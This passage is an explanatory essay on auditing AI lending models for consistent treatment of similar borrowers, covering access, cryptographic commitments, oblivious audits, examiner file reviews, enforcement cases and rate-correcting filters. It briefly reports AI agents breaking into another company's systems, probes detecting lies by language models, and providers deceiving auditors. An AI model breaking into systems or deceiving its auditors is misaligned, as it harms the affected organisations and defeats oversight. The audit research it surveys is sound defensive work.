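A customer may also ask the lender to erase her data. Solozobov notes that unalterable records conflict with the GDPR's rules on erasure, and mentions systems that store some of the data separately to avoid this. If the lender keeps only a cryptographic fingerprint of Anna's file in the permanent log, it can delete the file itself. The fingerprint would still show that a record had existed, but the monitor could no longer compare Anna's rate with Carla's.

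### Who can see what

How much of this information a monitor gets depends mostly on who runs it. The table describes typical positions, but the details vary between countries and lenders.

| | Internal monitor | Regulator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past applications and offers | Everything in the log | What the law allows it to demand | Published data, or files that customers volunteer |
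| Rates for invented applicants | Yes | If the lender must provide them | Only from a public service, such as an online rate calculator |
| Scores and internals | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely, unless the model is public |
| Overrides and model versions | If the lender logs them | If the lender logs them and hands them over | Almost never |
| Independence from the lender | Little | High | High |

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in ten areas, including credit scoring. Every area required some documentation of the model. In most, a regulator or court could ask to test the model with chosen inputs and could request training data or code, so a regulator's access may depend on whether it asks.

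A monitor with decision-only access, which excludes scores, internals and training data, can detect breaches of the margin norm if it also has the applicants' details. An outside researcher usually lacks those details. A hundred volunteers could show her their offers, but they would form only 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a million is comparable, as in the earlier example with six features, she would almost certainly find no comparable pair.

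Queries with invented applicants solve this problem, because the researcher can make the applications as similar as she likes. But they show how the network behaves today. Past files show what customers were offered under earlier versions and after managers' changes, so a regulator investigating Carla's complaint needs them. A regulator deciding whether the lender may keep using the network would learn more from queries.

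Outside investigators may get only narrow access, even with an official invitation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

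### How much deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much an audit improves with deeper access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, as auditors in three artificial tasks. They varied each probe's size, the amount of data it had and how much of the audited model it could access.

In one task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps on synthetic data. For reasonably large probes, increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to raw scores and internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. They explain that the outputs already contain the necessary information because the gap is a difference between average outputs.

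The result was different when the probe was used to check whether a reported answer was really the model's answer to a given query. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With access only to yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data it had. Access to the model's raw scores added 0.08 on average, and the internal layers together added roughly another 0.11, so even full access gave an average of only about 0.7.

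The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 examples but no access to internal layers, the probes scored 0.90 on the same scale. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. This advantage did not carry over well to new kinds of lies. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but 0.67 on others.

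The task about group gaps is the closest to checking the margin norm, since both concern outputs. Its results suggest that a lender's auditor should ask for more files before asking for the network's internals. But the evidence is limited, because the classifiers were tiny and an average gap between groups differs from a large difference between two people. The probes also learned from more than 1,000 classifiers with known gaps, which an auditor of one lender would not have.

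Internal access can still reveal a problem that ordinary queries miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked language models to rate 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Changing the stated gender in each profile changed Llama-3.1-8B's average chance of giving a bad rating by only 0.7 percentage points. They then left the gender out and adjusted the numbers inside the model along a direction associated with gender. This produced a gap of about 5 percentage points, with worse ratings when the adjustment was toward male.

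To check whether the larger gap was real, Cyberey and colleagues went back to ordinary queries, but gave the profiles first names instead of a stated gender. With names used almost only by men or almost only by women, the gap was 4.3 points. When they also included less strongly gendered names, it fell to as little as 0.5. So the larger gap was visible in the model's outputs, but only with the right queries.

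The internal test doesn't always find a larger gap than changing the stated gender does. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps were 1.2 and 1.3 points respectively. The test also assumes that the model represents gender along a single direction, and for Ministral-8B, two ways of finding that direction gave gaps of 2.4 and 0.9 points. It measures how strongly ratings respond to an internal change, not how differently the model treats two real applicants. For the margin norm, an auditor could use the test to decide which invented applicants to try, but would still need those applicants' rates to establish a breach.

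### Checking that the audit covers the real system

An audit is useful only if the auditor examines the system that customers deal with. A provider may show the auditor a different system, deliberately or by mistake, for instance because the test service runs an old version. Even small differences between the two systems can matter. In an audit that compares 200 men with 200 women, each changed answer moves the gap in approval rates by half a percentage point, and for the margin norm, a single wrong rate can hide a breach.

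As a safeguard, the lender can commit to a model version by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. If the auditor later receives the file, she can check that it is the same one. Calculating the fingerprint takes very little computation, but the lender has to keep every old version in working order, along with the software that prepares its inputs. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions so that a dispute about a decision concerns the model that made it.

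The fingerprint identifies a file, but it doesn't prove that this file set Carla's rate. To check that, the auditor can rerun past applications on the stored version and compare the results with offer letters that customers still have, allowing for rounding and recorded overrides. If 300 randomly chosen letters all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of offers differ. The check assumes that the network always gives the same output for the same input.

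A commitment also doesn't show why the lender chose this model over other, equally accurate ones. Chou and colleagues argue that even complete code and training data won't reveal whether a developer chose a model for its effect on particular cases. They recommend that developers register in advance how they will build and select a model, though none of the areas they reviewed required it. Registering a plan is easy for a single analysis, such as evidence for a court case, but much harder for a lender that keeps updating its model.

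### Audits the provider cannot recognise

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of test cases. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads the answers for a random subset, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching records without revealing which ones. She includes some control cases whose real answers she already has from another source, such as the provider's public service, and checks whether the committed answers match them.

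The provider doesn't know which cases count, so it would have to change many more answers to be confident of affecting the result. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for data on 30,000 credit-card customers, where a model's predictions differed by 2.8 percentage points between men and women. To hide half of this gap, the provider would have to change 152 answers instead of 38. With 50 control cases, the auditor's chance of noticing would rise from 20% to 36%.

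That is a clear improvement, but the auditor would still probably miss the changes. By the same formula, she would need about 330 control cases for a 95% chance of noticing them, compared with about 660 in an ordinary audit. A lender's customers could supply such cases from their offer letters.

Retrieval takes few resources. With a database of about 130 megabytes, each query took 28 milliseconds and transferred about 300 kilobytes. Running the model on every test case and collecting the controls take more. The method assumes that the regulator can require the lender to take part, and that the test cases resemble the lender's real applicants. If they don't, a good result may not apply to those applicants.

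Godinot and colleagues designed the audit for gaps between groups and expect it to work for other measures. To check the margin norm, the auditor would have to select comparable applicants in pairs, because if she chose half of the test cases individually at random, she would see both rates for only about a quarter of the pairs.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Godinot and colleagues mention systems that use such proofs to show that a provider trained a model fairly, or that the model's decisions in use met a fairness standard. The guarantees are strong, but the provider has to cooperate and the proofs can require a lot of computation. Secure hardware is an alternative that protects a calculation from interference and can confirm which program ran, but the auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

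In principle, a lender could commit to its whole log and prove that no comparable pair in it exceeds the margin, without showing anyone the applications. A laptop can compare all the pairs among 100,000 decisions in minutes, but proving that a calculation is correct usually takes far more computing than doing it.

The proof would also apply only to the log, so it could not show that the lender had included every offer or recorded every income correctly. Customers could check part of this if each received a receipt for their entry in the committed log. Carla could then confirm that her 6.40% was there, and if the receipt also listed her income, she could spot a typing error in it. But this would work only for customers who checked their receipts.

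## How lenders are monitored in practice

US bank examiners can check a pairwise norm by hand, using a comparative file review. They look for applicants whom a lender treated worse than others who were no better qualified, and ask the lender to explain the difference. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) describes the method. It was issued by five agencies that then supervised US lenders (the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA). The norm they check is narrower than the margin norm, because it covers only differences linked to a legally protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. If Anna and Carla belong to the same groups, examiners have no reason to compare their rates.

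### Comparing files by hand

Examiners first decide what to review, such as one mortgage product at one branch over the past twelve months. They then draw two samples, one of refused applicants from a protected group and one of approved applicants from a control group. If the lender has more than 150 such refusals and more than 250 such approvals, they read 75 to 150 of the refusals and 100 to 300 of the approvals. If there are fewer than five refusals or 20 approvals, examiners need not compare the two groups, so a small lender can go unchecked because it has too few files.

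From these samples, examiners keep only the marginal cases, meaning applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. The agencies had found discrimination more likely in this group, where staff have more discretion. Examiners pick the marginal refusals and approvals together, going back and forth between the two sets to find close matches. No formula defines "marginal", so this step depends on the examiner's judgement.

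Next, they sort the refusals by the reason the lender gave and rank the applicants in each list, starting with the benchmark, the one who came closest to qualifying. Suppose a lender refused four people because their debt payments were too high, at 41%, 43%, 44% and 47% of income. The benchmark is the applicant at 41%. If the marginal approvals were at 38%, 39%, 42% and 45%, the first two need no explanation. The applicant approved at 42% was no better qualified than the benchmark, and the one approved at 45% was no better qualified than three of the people refused. The lender then has to explain four pairs of approved and refused applicants.

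The benchmark saves a lot of work, since any approved applicant who is better qualified than the benchmark is also better qualified than everyone further down the list. This shortcut works because each list ranks applicants by a single factor. A monitor for the margin norm cannot use the shortcut, since it has to compare applicants who differ in several ways.

Examiners ask whether the approved applicant was equally or less qualified than the denied one. They don't measure the distance between applicants or apply a numerical margin, so their method is closer to a fortiori reasoning than to the margin norm.

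Examiners can also notice things that a program comparing log entries would miss. In an example from the 2009 procedures, a lender approved one applicant after counting his overtime pay, which brought his debt ratio down to 42%. It refused another applicant whose debt ratio was recorded as 46%, but would have been 41% if the lender had counted her overtime too. Examiners must therefore use 41% for her. A monitor that compared the recorded 42% and 46% would find nothing wrong. Examiners also compare how much help applicants got, such as whether staff gave both a chance to correct a credit report error.

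When examiners find a suspicious pair, the lender can explain the difference. If the explanation isn't credible, the agency may find that the lender discriminated, and it doesn't have to prove prejudice. If the evidence is too weak to establish a pattern, examiners enlarge the sample.

A review that finds no breach is much weaker evidence than one that finds a breach. The largest samples, 150 refusals and 300 approvals, contain 45,000 pairs of one refusal and one approval, but a lender with 1,000 refusals in the protected group and 10,000 approvals in the control group has 10 million. Because the files are hand-picked, the results also can't be used to estimate the breach rate in the unreviewed files.

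The manual comparison suits human underwriters better than learned models. When a lender uses credit scores, examiners focus on cases where staff overrode the score. If a learned model sets a lender's rates, the comparison would therefore mostly cover the changes managers make to them. Some agencies switch to statistical methods if a lender uses scoring or makes many home loans.

### From similar applicants to group averages

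Two public inquiries began with complaints that a lender had treated similar people differently, but relied mainly on statistics about groups.

Upstart, a lending platform, uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, partly from data about borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test Upstart's model as an independent monitor.

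The monitor took no position on the original complaint and used different methods. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2022) describes two measures. For approvals, the monitor divided a protected group's approval rate by the control group's and looked for a fairer model if the result was below 0.90. Approval rates of 45% and 52%, for example, give about 0.87. For interest rates, it divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely rates vary, and set the threshold at 0.30. If rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the averages could differ by 1.5 points, six times the margin in the running example, without further review.

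Neither measure accounts for creditworthiness. The monitor left it out because even a legitimate lending criterion may have an alternative that harms a group less. This makes sense for a test of group outcomes, but it means the test never compares similar applicants.

The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants were also offered somewhat worse interest rates in some tests, but these gaps stayed within the threshold. The monitor found no evidence that any single input stood in for race, national origin, sex or age, though it could not rule out that combinations of inputs inside the model did. It also found an alternative model that would probably have reduced the approval gap. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend using the same method on later versions.

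Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, according to the monitor's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024). But Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Suppose the current model scores 80 on an accuracy measure, with a likely range of 78 to 82, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 is within the range. Upstart would estimate the difference between the two models directly. If both ran on the same data, that estimate might be precise, say between 0.8 and 1.2 points, and Upstart could reject the fairer model as less accurate.

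Both calculations can be correct, because a real difference can be too small to matter in practice. Relman Colfax accepts that a court could choose either approach, but warns that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to match the old one exactly.

The second inquiry began in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that he had been offered an Apple Card credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had set both limits. A co-founder of Apple soon described a similar gap. Unlike most borrowers, spouses can often compare their offers.

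The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the regulator's analysis of data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The regulator used regression, which can estimate how much credit characteristics explain the outcomes and whether an applicant's sex makes any further difference. It concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no violation of fair lending law. Goldman Sachs also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator, citing factors such as credit score, debts and income. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

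This regression comes closer to monitoring the margin norm than Upstart's ratios do, because it accounts for applicants' finances. But it still measures averages, so like the group monitors described earlier, it can miss large differences between individuals.

The bank explained its decisions by checking each one individually against its own policy. These explanations could show that the spouses' files differed, but not that the differences justified a limit 20 times as high. The New York State Department of Financial Services did not report the largest gap between comparable applicants, so its investigation does not establish how consistently the bank treated individuals. Within days of the complaints, Goldman Sachs raised the limits of the entrepreneur's wife and the Apple co-founder's wife to match their husbands'.

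### A model built on inconsistent decisions

Earnest, a student-loan company, is the closest of these lenders to the one in the 2019 claim. Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The settlement agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations. Earnest denies them, and the settlement avoided a trial.

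According to the allegations, Earnest's underwriters could override its models' recommendations on approvals and prices until 2018. The company had no written policy on these exceptions and no practice of recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to balance them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm, for example, could get a better rate than the model's score supported. As a result, Earnest sometimes gave two applicants with similar finances different outcomes.

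Earnest then designed a model for new student loans that replicated, in part or in whole, its earlier decisions on refinancing. This is the method described in the first half of the 2019 claim. Its weakness, which Collins and colleagues found in 1988, is that past decisions may themselves treat similar people differently. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office lists this copying among Earnest's failures to guard against unfair lending.

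The allegation about similar applicants doesn't mention race or sex. The state relied on its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which isn't limited to protected groups. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to treating something like the margin norm as a legal duty. But no court ruled on it, and the agreement doesn't specify how many pairs of applicants the state found or how similar they were.

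Earnest agreed to test its underwriting models every year and after events such as a model update. It must also keep a list of its models, with their training data, parameters and dates of use. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision and any price offered. It must keep documentation of its decisions for four years, and Massachusetts can ask for the raw data on customers in the state.

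A monitor with those records could largely check compliance with the margin norm, but the settlement doesn't require anyone to do so. It calls for "fair lending testing" without specifying what counts as a similar applicant, how large a difference is acceptable or whether the tests must compare pairs.

### The law in December 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The comparative file review tests for disparate treatment, while the approval ratios in the Upstart case measure possible disparate impact.

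Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the ban on disparate impact. In April 2025, an executive order told them to remove the concept from guidance, regulation and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit, does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It deleted wording that dated from 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

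Mortgage lenders still have reasons to measure gaps between groups. When the rule came out in April, lenders could still be held liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, though the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

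On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

Regulators now measure fewer group gaps, and they may also be comparing fewer individual files, even though disparate treatment remains illegal. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two similar files with different outcomes are only indirect evidence. Cooley report that the OCC, which supervises national banks, has deferred its upcoming fair lending exams. Examiners would use those exams to apply the appendices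 on sample sizes and marginal cases in the OCC's handbook, *Fair Lending*.

In the European Union, the AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under the text adopted in 2024, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and lenders must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, which is known as post-market monitoring. These duties could give a monitor useful records, but they don't require anyone to compare similar applicants.

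The 2024 text made the duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. Readers therefore can't tell from the original text alone whether the duties already bind a lender.

### What banks and supervisors check day to day

There is little public evidence about routine monitoring inside banks. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One bank used a simple model with about ten variables, alongside its older business rules, to help staff assess mortgage applications. The model gave applications a traffic-light colour. The bank gave those staff little detail about how the model worked so that nobody could game it.

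One of the Dutch supervisors checked whether banks followed a lending standard that limits how much a person may borrow given their financial situation. An interviewee called these checks the supervisor's main way of protecting borrowers. The standard is a single-decision norm, like the 30%-of-income rule, and it applies whatever a model recommends.

Supervisors also look at how much discretion lenders give their staff. In 2021 the New York State Department of Financial Services said that, in examinations over the previous year, it had found some lenders that gave staff too much discretion in evaluating applications. Excessive discretion can lead to inconsistent treatment, but finding it doesn't show which applicants the lender treated inconsistently.

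Lenders pay close attention to the accuracy of their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued model-risk guidance that asked banks to validate their models and keep checking how they performed. In 2024 Relman Colfax reported that some institutions set a limit on how far performance may fall before they reject a model. For instance, a lender might accept a drop of up to 5% between the development data and data from a later period. This comparison catches drift, a change over time in the applicants or in how well the model predicts, but it doesn't catch unequal treatment of similar people.

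US law also requires lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. Earnest's staff allegedly had to choose from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the real reasons, so they sometimes picked a different one. The settlement requires a way to confirm that each reason is accurate, which can be done one file at a time.

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023), a study of two checklists for governments buying AI systems, offers one explanation for this pattern. It concludes that monitoring is relatively easy once someone has specified a metric, and lists limits on outputs, shifts in the data and measures of group fairness among the things that existing methods can track. The paper considers it an open question what to log so that an auditor can later investigate unfairness to a group nobody had thought of. The margin norm poses a similar problem,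 because nobody can monitor it until the lender has chosen a measure of similarity.

### Whether these checks would catch Carla's rate

Lenders and regulators mostly monitor group gaps, accuracy, drift, affordability and stated reasons. They compare similar applicants only in limited circumstances. Suppose Carla earns $5,090 a month and pays 6.40%, while Anna earns $5,040 and pays 6.10%, and their other details match. The table shows whether each check would reveal this breach.

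| Check | Would it reveal the breach? |
|---|---|
| Comparative file review of interest rates | Only if Carla is in the protected group, Anna is in the control group and examiners compare their files |
| Ratio of approval rates | No, because both women were approved |
| Gap in average rates between groups | No, because one pair hardly affects an average |
| Regression on sex or race | No, though it may show a wider pattern if many people in Carla's group overpay |
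| Lending standard | No, if both can afford their loans |
| Accuracy and drift | No, because these checks don't compare borrowers |
| Reasons for refusal | No, because the lender refused neither of them |
| Complaint | Only if Carla finds out what Anna pays |

Examiners would probably miss it even in the file review. When they compare interest rates at a large lender using samples, they read the files of at most 75 borrowers from the protected group and 100 from the control group. If the groups have 2,000 and 10,000 borrowers, and examiners chose at random, the chance of picking both Carla and Anna would be about 1 in 2,700. Examiners improve these odds by looking for borrowers who seem to have got unusually good or bad terms.

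The result also depends on which woman earns more. If Carla earned $5,040 and Anna $5,090, Anna would be slightly better qualified and examiners would have no overlap to question, but the 0.30-point gap would still breach the margin norm.

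## Ways to make the norm easier to monitor

A lender that wants to detect breaches like Carla's can replace the margin norm with one that a monitor can check in a single file, or use a model whose decisions are simple to verify. It can also correct rates before customers see them, or test its network on invented applicants. All of these options have drawbacks, and some miss breaches.

### A published rate grid

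Suppose the lender publishes a grid of rates by monthly income, with 6.25% for incomes from $5,000 to $5,499 and 6.00% for incomes from $5,500 to $5,999. The network may still adjust each borrower's rate, but by no more than 0.15 percentage points. This replaces the pairwise margin norm with a single-decision norm. Carla could then check her rate against the grid without knowing what Anna pays.

But the grid and the margin norm can give different results. In this table, the applicants differ only in income, and two of them are comparable if their incomes are at most $100 apart.

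| Applicant | Income | Rate | Rates the grid allows | Grid | Margin norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $5,040 | 6.10% | 6.10% to 6.40% | Kept | Broken, with Carla |
| Carla | $5,090 | 6.40% | 6.10% to 6.40% | Kept | Broken, with Anna |
| Emma | $5,300 | 6.45% | 6.10% to 6.40% | Broken | Kept |
| Frank | $5,480 | 6.35% | 6.10% to 6.40% | Kept | Broken, with Grace |
| Grace | $5,520 | 5.90% | 5.85% to 6.15% | Kept | Broken, with Frank |

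The grid misses two breaches. Anna and Carla are in the same band, where rates may differ by 0.30 points, and Frank and Grace are on opposite sides of a band edge. The grid also wrongly flags Emma, who has no comparable borrower.

With narrower income bands, a monitor can catch every breach of the margin norm without comparing borrowers. Suppose the published rate falls by 0.05 points with each $100 band, and the network may adjust it by up to 0.10 points in either direction. Applicants whose incomes differ by at most $100 are always in the same band or neighbouring ones, so their rates can differ by at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25 points. If every file stays within the adjustment limit, the lender has kept the margin norm.

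This check produces more false alarms. If the published rate for Anna's band is still 6.25%, her 6.10% fails the check even if Carla went to another bank. By contrast, Alechina and colleagues' replacement norms never produce false alarms but miss some breaches.

The finer grid also leaves the lender little freedom. If comparable applicants can be one band apart in each of ten features, the ten steps and two adjustments must total no more than 0.25 points. With adjustments of up to 0.10 points, each step could be only 0.005 points, so the lender could hardly charge more for riskier loans. A network that is allowed to change a published rate by only 0.10 points also adds little to the grid.

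### Bounds that are too tight or too loose

Aler Tubella and colleagues ask how fine-grained the norms should be. They warn that bounds that are too rough may rule out many decisions that would have been compliant, while bounds that are too specific may stop the system from adapting. If a lender has to charge at least one point above the central bank's rate to cover its costs, their two caps tied to that rate show that the same bound can be too tight in one year and too loose in another.

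| Central bank's rate | Lender's lowest workable rate | Cap at 1.5 times the central bank's rate | Cap at the central bank's rate plus 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% |

A cap at 1.5 times the central bank's rate and a cap at that rate plus two points are equal when the central bank's rate is 4%. When the rate is 1% or lower, the lender cannot work within the 1.5-times cap. When it is 8%, the 1.5-times cap lets the lender charge identical borrowers rates three points apart. The plus-two-points cap always leaves one point of room, which is workable but four times the margin.

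The Glass-Box paper's norms on affordability and property value are also easy to check. But they specify only when the bank should approve a loan, so a lender could follow both and still charge Anna and Carla very different rates.

### Models that are simple to verify

The lender could keep the norm and replace the network with a simple formula. For example, the rate might fall by 0.05 points for each extra $100 of monthly income and rise by 0.03 points for each extra $5,000 borrowed. If comparable applicants differ by at most those amounts, their rates can differ by at most 0.08 points. Anyone can prove this by hand, and the monitor then only has to recalculate each borrower's rate and check that the lender charged it.

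A model can also calculate rates from named precedents. Suppose the lender keeps a fixed archive in which a borrower with an income of $5,000 pays 6.60% and one with $5,300 pays 6.00%. Two borrowers' rates may differ by up to 0.25 percentage points for each $100 difference in their incomes. For a new applicant with $5,100, the 6.60% loan allows rates from 6.35% to 6.85%, and the 6.00% loan allows rates from 5.50% to 6.50%. Only rates from 6.35% to 6.50% satisfy both limits, and the model uses the midpoint, 6.425%.

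If the archive satisfies the Lipschitz condition, this method satisfies it for every possible applicant. By the McShane–Whitney extension theorem, the lowest and highest permitted rates both satisfy the condition everywhere, and so does their midpoint. Two new borrowers who are similar to each other will therefore get similar rates, which comparing each of them only with the archive would not ensure. The lender can also name the two precedents that determined the rate.

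The method works poorly for unusual applicants. *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the highest and lowest permitted values to measure how strongly known cases constrain a new one. In the example, the gap is 0.15 points. For an applicant with an income of $6,300, it would be 5 points, so the midpoint would be little better than a guess. The lender could refer such applicants to an underwriter, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the underwriter's decisions.

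Limiting how much rates can differ between similar borrowers may make the rates less accurate. Dwork and colleagues look for the decision rule with the smallest loss among all those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and they let the lender define the loss. Suppose the risks of two loans justify rates of 6.00% and 7.00%, but the borrowers are so similar that their rates may differ by only 0.25 points. If the lender splits the error equally, it charges 6.375% and 6.625%, so the first borrower pays 0.375 points too much and the second 0.375 points too little.

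It is unclear how much accuracy a mortgage lender would lose overall. Zhang and Sun's networks lost less than one percentage point on average, but they only had to ignore a sensitive attribute. Underwriters agreed with 98% of the approvals GENIUS recommended, and they could read its reasoning, but that result dates from 1995 and doesn't show how well the program predicted defaults. A lender could get a better estimate by comparing how well a simple model and its ordinary network predict defaults on the same old loans.

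### Correcting rates before the offer

The lender could also keep its network and correct the rates afterwards, as the gate described earlier did when it capped Carla's rate at 6.35%. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general method, designed for data privacy and for testing functions. The filter takes any function and changes some of its values so that the result satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

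Suppose four applicants have monthly incomes of $5,000, $5,100, $5,200 and $5,300, and the network proposes rates of 6.40%, 6.30%, 7.00% and 6.20%. The limit is again 0.25 points per $100. The filter works as follows:

1. It lists every pair whose rates differ by more than the limit. The 7.00% rate is too far from each of the other three, and there are no other breaches.
2. It chooses a set of applicants that includes at least one member of every listed pair. Here the applicant with the 7.00% rate is enough.
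3. It keeps all the other rates and works out the lowest rate that each of them allows the chosen applicant. These are 6.40 − 0.50 = 5.90%, 6.30 − 0.25 = 6.05% and 6.20 − 0.25 = 5.95%.
4. It gives the applicant the highest of these, 6.05%, which satisfies all three limits.

The condition would have allowed any rate from 6.05% to 6.45%. A lender that wanted to stay closer to the network's 7.00% could choose 6.45% instead.

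Finding the smallest set in step 2 can take a long time, so the faster version of the filter picks breaching pairs that have no applicant in common until it can find no more, then resets both members of each pair. This changes at most twice as many rates as necessary. In the example, it might pick the applicants with 6.30% and 7.00% and lower their rates to 6.15% and 5.95%, although the 6.30% rate did not need to change. If the network already satisfies the condition, the filter changes nothing.

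A mortgage lender can't use the four steps as they stand, because applications arrive one at a time and the lender can't withdraw old offers. Lange and colleagues also give a version that calculates one corrected value on request and keeps it consistent with all the values it might have to give later. The number of operations grows roughly as the number of features raised to a power that depends on how many permitted steps fit into the full range of rates. If rates span 5 points and each step is 0.25, 20 steps fit. Even if the power were only 20, ten features would need about 10²⁰ operations. Lange and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no filter of this kind can avoid such steep growth.

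*Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) describes correcting a batch of decisions together while changing the model's original decisions as little as possible. The direct method needs a constraint for every pair of applicants, so 100,000 applicants would require about 5 billion constraints. Working in batches would suit a lender that decides all its applications at the end of each month, but not one that answers customers as they apply.

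### Limits in one direction

The gate had no permissible rate for David, because two comparable borrowers already paid 6.00% and 6.60%. A norm proposed by Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, avoids this problem. It allows a new decision to be better for the applicant than earlier decisions in similar cases, but not much worse. Applied to interest rates, it requires a new applicant x to get a rate of at most

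r(a) + L × d(x, a), for every earlier borrower a,

where r(a) is that borrower's rate. With the running example's fixed margin, David must get 6.25% or less, so the lender can always make him an offer. Anna could also get 6.10% if Carla had come first and got 6.40%, whereas the two-sided margin norm would have required the lender to charge Anna at least 6.15%.

The one-sided norm doesn't protect people who apply early. If Carla applied before Anna, Carla would pay 0.30 points more, and the monitor would report no breach.

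Gupta and Kamble also show that a two-sided norm can be costly for a lender that is still learning how much to lend. Suppose a bank enters a new market and makes a loan to its first 18-year-old customer. If it may never treat identical applicants differently, it must lend the same amount to every later 18-year-old, even if that amount proves wrong. Except in trivial cases, its expected loss compared with the best fair policy grows in proportion to the number of loans.

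Under the one-sided norm, the bank can start with small loans for everyone, learn who repays and then lend more to some of them. The average loss per loan then shrinks towards zero in a broad range of cases. But learning can be slow, because small loans may be a poor guide to who would default on large ones. A mortgage lender using this approach would have to start with high rates, and its rates for any given kind of borrower could only fall. To be able to raise its rates when the central bank did, it would need to apply the norm to the premium over the central bank's rate.

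### Shields and guardrails

Other programs that correct decisions before release enforce norms about groups. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes programs, called shields, that keep two groups' approval rates within a set distance of each other. For each decision, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it. Another program prepares the shield by working backwards from the end of a fixed period. It assigns an infinite penalty to any final counts of applicants and approvals in each group that break the norm. For each earlier set of counts, it then calculates whether following or overriding the recommendation has the lower expected penalty.

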